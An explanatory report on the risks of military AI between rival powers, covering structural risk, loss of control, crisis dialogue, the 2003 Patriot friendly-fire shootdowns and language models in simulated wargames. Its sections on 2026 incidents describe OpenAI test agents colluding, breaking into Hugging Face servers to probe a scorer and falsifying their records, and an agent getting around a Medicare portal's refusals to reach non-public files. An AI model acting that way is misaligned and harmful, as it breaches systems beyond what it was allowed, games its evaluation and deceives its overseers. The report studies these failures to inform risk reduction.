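# Military AI as a shared danger for the major powers, and the dialogue mechanisms meant to contain it

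## Why military AI endangers rival powers together, and what dialogue could do

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, manage supplies, steer drones and recommend targets. The spread of AI into military work and command is called the militarisation of AI. It creates an unusual danger between rivals because their forces operate near each other in the same seas, airspace and computer networks. A fault in one country's system can kill another country's people, or convince its government that an attack has begun.

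An uncrewed patrol boat could misread its sensors and turn at speed towards a foreign destroyer. The destroyer's captain had no part in testing the boat's software and cannot switch it off. Even if the captain's government made all its own systems safe, its ships would still face this danger. Neither side can remove the danger alone, so even hostile governments have a reason to talk about it.

### How far adoption has gone

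Much of the AI in current military use is decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends options or targets to a human who decides. According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, an account of the May 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue defence summit in Singapore, the Pentagon confirmed that US forces had used "advanced AI tools" to sift data and speed up targeting decisions in their campaign against Iran. That campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets in total, which is not a count of those AI helped to choose. Ukrainian forces use machine-learning models trained on years of battlefield footage to identify targets and coordinate drones.

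The United States plans to go much further. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The US military has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations and notes that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. Support there looks tenuous, to judge by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. (A regional body with almost the same name, which U.S. Southern Command's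 *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes, dates from April and is a separate thing.)

The money is also still only a request, which shows what the Pentagon wants more reliably than what it will get. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. In late November 2026 congressional leaders had still not agreed on a defence total for that year, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported.

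An executive order of September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains. The new name can mislead readers of recent US documents, since it does not mean that the systems have surpassed human beings.

China calls the building of AI into its armed forces "intelligentization". In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026) places it among President Xi Jinping's goals for the People's Liberation Army: basic modernisation by 2035 and a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, gives no budgets or unit numbers, so his essay shows the direction of Chinese policy but not its scale. States guard their AI capabilities closely, and Garcia (2026) argues in *Global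 Catastrophic Risks 2026* that this secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst about each other.

### From competition to a misread accident

Some of the danger is structural risk, which arises from how competing actors respond to a technology and to each other, without any single fault or ill intent. One example is the pressure on two governments to field targeting programs before anyone has found the bugs, which are themselves ordinary technical faults.

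Much of that pressure comes from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. For example, one country may buy drones to protect its coast. If a neighbour sees that those drones can reach its own ports and buys drones in response, both countries have spent money and feel more exposed than before.

The argument about AI also begins with the fear of falling behind. Qi describes two militaries that speed up their investment because they lack mutual trust and good channels of communication. The United States has made this official policy. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US government now calls the Defense Department, made "Military AI Dominance" its aim. Hegseth wrote in that memo, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough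 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what its makers and users intend, so Hegseth was openly accepting some loss of safety to move faster.

That choice leads to faster fielding. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes a January speech in which Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of AI deployment. Hegseth also set up a team that can waive any non-statutory requirement, and said the department would now treat barriers in "test and evaluation," among other things, as operational risks.

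Garcia expects faster fielding to mean less testing, because competition tempts states to deploy systems before they have tested them enough. Some evidence supports this. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing from 94 staff to 45. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office had lost capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they now covered weapons outside their expertise, and that forces were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

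This evidence has limits. The office oversees weapons of every kind, and the auditors did not single out AI. The individual services still run their own tests, and in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. Qi also points to a standing Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. There is now less independent checking, but nobody has yet shown that the weapons have become less safe.

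Another danger is shorter decision time. At the Singapore summit Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's Army Rocket Force, said that AI creates a fog in which "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, called AI a huge escalation risk and added that armies would use it anyway. The pressure to hurry comes more from the rivalry than from the software. Software that does a staff's afternoon of work in a minute could give a commander more time to think, but one who expects the enemy's software to be just as quick will probably use that time to act sooner.

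At the end of this chain, a government has little time and no way to tell whether an opaque foreign system has malfunctioned or is following orders. In the opening essay of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

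The evidence gets weaker as the argument proceeds. Official statements document the fear and the haste, and an audit partly documents the thinner testing. The evidence for shorter decision time is officers' testimony. The misread accident is a forecast, and neither Qi nor Garcia names a case in which a government mistook an AI malfunction for an attack. The documents behind the early steps are also American, and an equally detailed case about China would need similar Chinese records. Still, the forecast requires only that each step make the next more likely, and a single misread accident would give both sides another reason to fear falling behind.

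### Two ways of losing control

In an operational loss of control, a military system or its users act in ways commanders did not intend, because of error, speed, overtrust or interaction with an opponent's systems. For example, a radar crew with seconds to decide might see a passenger aircraft labelled as hostile, believe the label and fire. The system is still under human command, but the crew has trusted a wrong output. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias.

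In a technological loss of control, an AI system acts outside the bounds its developer or operator set, and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a navy might use an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) to probe the navy's own network for weaknesses. The agent could get into a foreign network and keep probing there after its operators have told it to halt.

Both failures can occur in the same incident. The navy's staff might notice strange traffic from the agent but leave it running because they assume the software is working properly, so overtrust prolongs a technological failure. The foreign government sees an intrusion and cannot tell which kind of failure caused it, or whether there was a failure at all. The kind of failure affects what the responsible side can honestly promise. A commander can order the radar crew to hold fire and tell the rival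 so, but one who has lost control of the agent can only report what it was doing and which measures might contain it.

Either failure could start an inadvertent escalation, a conflict that grows because an act has effects or meanings its author did not intend.

### Qi Haotian's three levels of risk

How far such a failure could spread depends on the level at which the military uses AI. Qi distinguishes three levels. At the tactical level, AI speeds up intelligence processing, gives unmanned systems more autonomy and shortens the time between spotting a target and striking it. Qi calls this one of the most direct and intense arenas of US-Chinese competition. He considers these applications fairly limited in scope, though their effects can spill over.

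At the theatre level, where a headquarters directs forces across a whole region, algorithms combine intelligence from many sources and help allocate firepower between services. The battle could move too fast for human commanders to keep up. Its pace could also "seduce" them, in Qi's word, so that an isolated incident turns into a confrontation they struggle to contain.

Qi sees two routes to disaster at the strategic level. The first is a threat to second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Better AI-enabled reconnaissance might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and a government that fears this might feel it must use its weapons or lose them. The second is misjudgment by leaders who, in a tense moment, rely on advice based on biased algorithms, flawed data, deepfakes or hacked systems. Qi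 adds that leaving the launch decision to a human is not enough, because AI enters at many points in the human-machine system around that decision. These include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state manages and uses its nuclear weapons.

Qi ranks his levels of danger by how bad the consequences could be, and gives no incidents or probabilities for any of them. Ranked by frequency, the order might well be reversed, because there are far more drones than nuclear warning centres and small accidents should be more common than large ones. The theatre level deserves particular attention because a headquarters there could respond to a small accident on a large scale. The second-strike argument is the most speculative part of the essay, which gives no evidence that AI can locate hidden nuclear forces. But a government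 could be frightened just by thinking that its rival might be close to doing so.

### Is this worse than a security dilemma?

Qi then argues that the competition is more than a security dilemma and could have worse effects, because both sides want to use new technology to change the status quo to their own advantage.

In a pure security dilemma, each government prefers mutual restraint even to a lead of its own, and arms only because it cannot be sure the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who would all prefer to catch a stag together but who each chase a hare if they doubt the rest. Reassurance can solve it, because each side will hold back if it is convinced that the other will. If each government instead prefers its own lead to mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round each side arms even if it fully believes that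 the other will not. Information alone then cannot produce restraint, which requires either a penalty for breaking it or a relationship long enough for each side to punish the other later.

If Qi is right, openness about military AI will achieve less than its supporters hope. His reading has some support. The Pentagon writes in its memo of building on the American lead over adversaries, in a passage that appears in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and China's goal of a world-class military implies a change in the military balance.

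But a government can want an advantage without wanting to overturn the status quo. If it expects its rival to cheat, it may want a lead as insurance, and if it is behind, it may want to catch up because it feels exposed. The same budgets and slogans fit a government seeking security and one seeking to overturn the status quo, which is why the security dilemma is so hard to escape. A few sentences before making the claim, Qi explains the acceleration by each side's fear of falling behind. He shows that both countries seek an advantage, but not that they would still seek it if they felt safe.

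The claim is weaker still when applied to accidents. Whatever weight the two governments give to gaining a lead over showing restraint, both presumably regard a war that neither chose as among the worst outcomes, so they can compete hard over weapons and still share an interest in avoiding mistakes. If Qi's diagnosis is right, though, each government will find it harder to believe the other's explanations. A government seeking an advantage might send a boat to test its rival's defences and then call it a malfunction. The rival knows this and will discount the explanation, even when it is true. Dialogue between such governments therefore has to give each side something it can check.

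### What dialogue could do before, during and after an incident

Proposals for such dialogue fall into three areas. Crisis communication covers the channels and procedures for exchanging messages quickly when an incident could lead to conflict. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are voluntary or agreed steps, such as notification or rules of conduct, that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict and interpret. Technical coordination is the exchange of definitions, test methods, safety techniques or incident data between experts from rival states.

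Before the boat sails, a CBM could oblige its navy to announce where it will operate and how far uncrewed craft must stay from crewed ships. Technical coordination could improve the boat itself if engineers on both sides compared methods for testing how navigation software responds when a sensor fails. This would be the most direct remedy but the hardest to get, because a test method can reveal a weakness. Even Chinese advocates of cooperation disagree about it. Qi would like limited sharing of testing practices, perhaps later, while Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, advises against rushing into military technical cooperation and would first build on principles that both governments already accept. For crisis communication, someone has to decide before the boat sails who answers the line and what that person may disclose.

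Once the boat has turned, there may be only minutes to respond. A message sent from one capital to another and then down to a ship could easily arrive after the collision, so crisis communication is more likely to prevent the retaliation than the accident. Qi's proposed incident message has a similarly modest purpose, which is to establish whether an anomaly is real and whether it is spreading. The CBM helps the captain sooner, because a boat outside its announced area is plainly breaking a rule, but the captain still can't tell whether the breach is a fault or a provocation. Technical coordination can do almost nothing in those minutes, except that officers who have already agreed on what "malfunction" means will waste less time arguing about it.

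Afterwards the two governments have to work out what happened. An open channel lets them exchange findings while tempers are high, and a CBM could commit them in advance to a joint inquiry. Technical coordination is especially useful here, because data about the failure would let the other navy look for the same flaw in its own boats. The data would also make an explanation more credible, since sensor logs are harder to dismiss than an apology, though it is uncertain whether any navy would hand over a weapon's logs. Little of this exists yet for military AI. Garcia describes CBMs as underdeveloped and finds no common framework for assessing the risks.

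The people who could build it meet in official talks between governments, known as Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts, known as Track 2. The experts are often scholars and retired officers, who may advise their governments. Officials can commit their states, but their meetings depend on political relations. Experts can explore awkward questions when officials are not speaking, but they cannot bind anyone and usually cannot discuss classified systems. For example, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues, whereas the US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed in May 2026 to resume them. Qi says that Track 2 talks have had tangible effects on policy but gives no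 example, and he concedes that bureaucratic barriers still keep many of their findings out of military decisions.

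## Two losses of control: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the AI agent incidents of 2026

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system believed wrong radar labels and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These were operational losses of control. Two well-documented technological losses of control occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents run by the US company OpenAI broke into computers that nobody had asked them to enter.

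Unlike current AI, which learns from data, Patriot's software in 2003 applied criteria that programmers had written. The shootdowns are still useful evidence because official inquiries reconstructed them in detail, and because a crew can trust a wrong label regardless of how the computer produced it.

### The Tornado

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this logic too "brittle" for lower and busier skies, where objects are harder to tell apart. The Army's first guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against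 Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley thinks the Army came away trusting it far too much.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it on their screen as a symbol heading straight at them. Their computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew queried it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that asks an aircraft for a coded reply, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and both men aboard the Tornado died instantly.

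The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about the air traffic around it. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much more specific to the known Iraqi threat.

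The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The IFF query was a weaker check than it looked, because the computer had already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The same missing reply then seemed to confirm the label it had helped to produce. The accident happened even though the crew had complied with their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, likewise concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense".

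### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, where operators also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery reported it too. According to a Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident" as the reports agreed, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, died.

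Hawley describes the last step differently. He writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready only as a preparation, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready meant firing it. He also writes that the "missile" was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley wrote 14 years later, but he had led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. The public documents do not settle which version is correct. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, noted that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. In Central Command's version, people took agreement between stations as proof, although a second report adds little if the same disturbance can cause false readings on both radars. In Hawley's version, the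 second look itself failed because the officer who used it did not know or remember what "ready" would do.

The weaknesses were already known. In a 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that tests in the region had shown too few aircraft were positively identified, and it advised crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board had seen the same poor IFF performance in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had written a 1992 paper warning against relying on the automatic mode.

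### Why a rare error becomes likely

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, with some 60 Patriot batteries deployed. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot crews could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable failure could kill someone.

Suppose that a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile with probability p on each flight. It gets one flight right with probability 1 − p and, if the flights are independent, gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore:

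1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of no mistakes in 40,000 flights is 0.9999^40,000, or about 2%. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore about 98%, and the average number would be four.

The same invented rate shows why a crew should doubt an alarm even from a very accurate system. Nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. If the system caught all nine and raised four false alarms, nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it had judged 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. The real record was not far from this, since Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements.

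The formula's assumption that errors are independent is optimistic, because a flaw in shared software or a batch of faulty IFF sets affects many encounters at once, so errors tend to cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes both a war with no errors and a war with several more likely than the formula implies. Between rivals, several errors together are the greater worry, since a government might accept one shootdown as an accident but interpret three as deliberate policy.

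There are also good reasons for the automation. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and none of the missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. People cannot carry out such an engagement manually in the time available. Hawley therefore wants crews to use the automatic mode prudently and to know when to doubt it. The Army added oversight and changed its training after 2003, but he reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests. People are very poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. With an inadequately trained crew, he writes, the Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of the operator.

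### Newer software, thinner evidence

Much less is known about AI that recommends targets in current wars. The Pentagon has confirmed that its forces used AI tools against Iran, but that does not show how often the tools were wrong, how carefully officers checked them, or whether any mistaken strike began with a recommendation. To show automation bias in a particular strike, an investigator would need records of the tool's output, the other evidence the officer had and the time the officer took to decide. Without such records, a claim that AI caused the strike is an allegation. The Tornado inquiry had records of roughly this kind.

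Crews using more conventional equipment also still mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy blamed misidentification under pressure, as well as degraded data links and identification. The ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

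AI decision support did not cause this failure, and a good AI tool might have prevented it by combining sources that a crew under attack has no time to compare. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had seen more of the airspace. But such a tool on the Gettysburg would have depended on the same failing equipment, and a hurried crew might well have trusted its clear answer more than their own confusing displays.

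### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using versions with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

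*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

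An outsider would not have guessed the agents' motive. They could already produce the data the test required, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their attempts to look up solutions, though it also describes them reasoning about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing on the test.

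OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much this mattered.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, it connected the attack to its own agents, and it made this public the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,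 reports from a talk by OpenAI that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

### The Medicare portal

A smaller breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. It opened non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

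OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, after 54 days, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It notified the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The government had not noticed the breach itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

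The Medicare case is more worrying in one respect, because nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, whereas the Hugging Face attack grew out of a hacking test.

The agents and both targets were civilian systems. Nobody died, and we can't infer from either incident how often a military agent would fail. Military networks may also be harder to enter or leave. But a well-funded developer lost track of its agents for days in one case and weeks in the other. A defence ministry that uses similar models would need some reason to think it would do better.

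### If the target had been a rival's military network

Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, already recognised that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but still referred to an "attacker" and a "campaign". The company supposed that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model that had none, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not raise the possibility of an accident at an AI company.

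A defence ministry would have even more reason to suspect an enemy. If the agents had entered a Chinese military logistics network instead, analysts there would have seen an intruder collecting passwords and moving from system to system over a weekend, as a foreign intelligence service might do to spy or prepare sabotage. They would probably have suspected the United States, and Beijing might have asked Washington for an explanation.

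If Washington had then asked OpenAI on 17 July, the company would have honestly denied involvement, because at that point it thought it might be a victim. Three days later it would have had to retract the denial, and Beijing could reasonably have concluded that the first answer was a lie. In the Australian case, an honest denial could have stood for almost eight weeks. Washington and Beijing announced an AI incident channel in September 2026, partly because of these incidents. Given the risk of a mistaken denial, whoever answers that channel may do better to say "we are checking" than to deny involvement.

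The victim has to choose between three explanations. In a malfunction, the system goes beyond what its operator intended. In misuse, someone such as a thief or a rogue employee turns it to a purpose that its owner never approved. In an attack, a government orders the intrusion. Different evidence would point to each:

| Evidence | Malfunction | Misuse | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task that the system received | Harmless, or aimed at something else | An unauthorised request from one user | An order that names the target |
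| The system's choice of files and machines | Odd, but useful for the original task | Useful to that user | Useful for intelligence or sabotage |
| The fate of any stolen data | Mostly unused | Sale, leak or extortion | Use by the state |
| The operator's behaviour on discovery | Stops the system and explains how it got in | Stops the user and opens an inquiry | Denies everything and tries to keep access |

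No single row is enough, because an agent on a legitimate hacking exercise has orders that look hostile, and a spy may leave stolen data unused for years. Investigators would normally take concealment as a sign of guilt, but it doesn't help here either. OpenAI's agents worked hard to falsify their own records, but they did it to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. Even logs are weak evidence when the suspected system could have edited them.

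The operator also holds the best evidence, which is the agents' task and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. A Chinese team investigating a Pentagon contractor would get far less, and would suspect that the Americans had selected or forged whatever it got.

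The operator's behaviour is more informative, because the victim can test some of it without trusting anyone. If Washington announces that it will shut the agents down at noon and the intrusion stops at noon, Beijing learns that Washington controls the source, but not whether the intrusion began by accident. Washington could also disclose how the agents got in and which accounts they hold, which would help Beijing shut them out. A government that was spying would be reluctant to give up that access, while one that had had an accident would lose fairly little, so the disclosure should count for more than a statement of regret. It still would not prove innocence, because a government that has been caught spying may decide that the access is lost anyway.

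### A minute or several weeks

A faster hotline would have made no difference in either case. The Patriot crew had about a minute, too little time for a message between capitals to stop the shot. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted more than four days, long enough for calls, but OpenAI did not know there was a problem to report. The missing safeguards were a working transponder on the Tornado, a more sceptical Patriot crew, and OpenAI watching its own agents.

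A shootdown is hard to miss, and wreckage can show whose missile it was. The victim's government would know quickly that its aircraft was gone but would have to guess why. The official explanations came far too late to help in a crisis. The British summary appeared 14 months after the Tornado was lost, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The victim of an intrusion may not know who did it, or even, as in Canberra, that anything has happened.

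The British got their explanation largely because they were allies. The US Army shared its evidence openly, and the board of inquiry acknowledged that its account would have been less accurate without it. If the Tornado had been Russian or Chinese, one side would have had the wreckage and the other the radar crew and their records. OpenAI, a private company, held most of the facts about the incidents involving its agents, so even the US government would have had to ask for them.

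Commanders could at least stop Patriot by order. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. The order seriously weakened the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain permission to fire.

OpenAI could also stop its agents, and it began to do so on 19 July, once it understood that something was wrong. In that sense, it lacked attention more than a way to stop them. But an earlier repair had failed, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service.

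Hugging Face could not control any of this. It could only cut network access at its own end, which it did on 13 July. A military headquarters could do the same, but in a crisis it might cut the links it needs to see what the other side is doing.

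## Language models in simulated crises

The Patriot crews had to judge a label on a screen, but in a slower crisis a leader's staff might ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, what to do next. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five such models on a simulated conflict in July 2023. Outsiders cannot observe how such advice turns out in real crises, so researchers have models make the decisions in simulated ones.

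In a typical experiment, a program gives a model a written briefing on the country it leads, recent events and the actions it may take. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses from those actions. Other models do the same for the other countries, the program works out the consequences, and a new turn begins with an updated briefing. Afterwards the researchers score the chosen actions by severity.

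### Eight countries, fourteen days

Rivera and colleagues invented eight countries with partly conflicting goals and simulated them for 14 turns, each representing one day. In each run, a single model played all eight countries. It chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack and including messages to other countries. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

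A de-escalating action scored −2, a neutral one 0 and a show of force 4. Non-violent escalation scored 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear strike 60.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. Average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start, though most of these rises could have been due to chance. GPT-3.5's score rose most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the calm scenario, which is a rise of 156%, not the 256% given in the paper. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions in that scenario and 0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama-2-Chat's, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none in any scenario. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so these rates don't show how the models a ministry could buy today would behave.

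The score adds up every action, so a model that acts more often can score higher even if it is less violent. In the calm scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without a single violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 even though it used force and occasionally nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that escalation depends heavily on the prompt, the written instructions a model receives. They reran the calm scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's word choices less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national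 security are premature.

That conclusion goes too far. They tested only one model, ten times per setting, and it still escalated somewhat. Their game also did not measure whether a country achieved its other goals, so a model that conceded everything would have scored well. If 50 words can reduce escalation, different wording can presumably increase it, and a staff officer in a hurry may not know which effect his wording will have.

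Rivera and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They tried several changes to their prompts, found no significant effect on the results, and presented the work as a proof of concept. They also expected real military users to give a model goals and a history, much as they had.

### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would have done better by giving the same crisis separately to 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces many small Chinese militia boats. Each team first recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties on the Chinese boats, and the team has to respond to Beijing's reaction.

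The game offered 21 possible actions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the experts and GPT-3.5 on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because with 48 human teams a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing. These were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

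The models simulated discussions poorly. Team members made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". It made no significant difference whether the instructions described everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. A commander who asked one of these models to simulate a staff debate would have got only one opinion. Lamparth and colleagues expect newer models to write better discussions, but they doubt that extra training will make the models' strategic preferences predictable.

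### Kenneth Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had them lead two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

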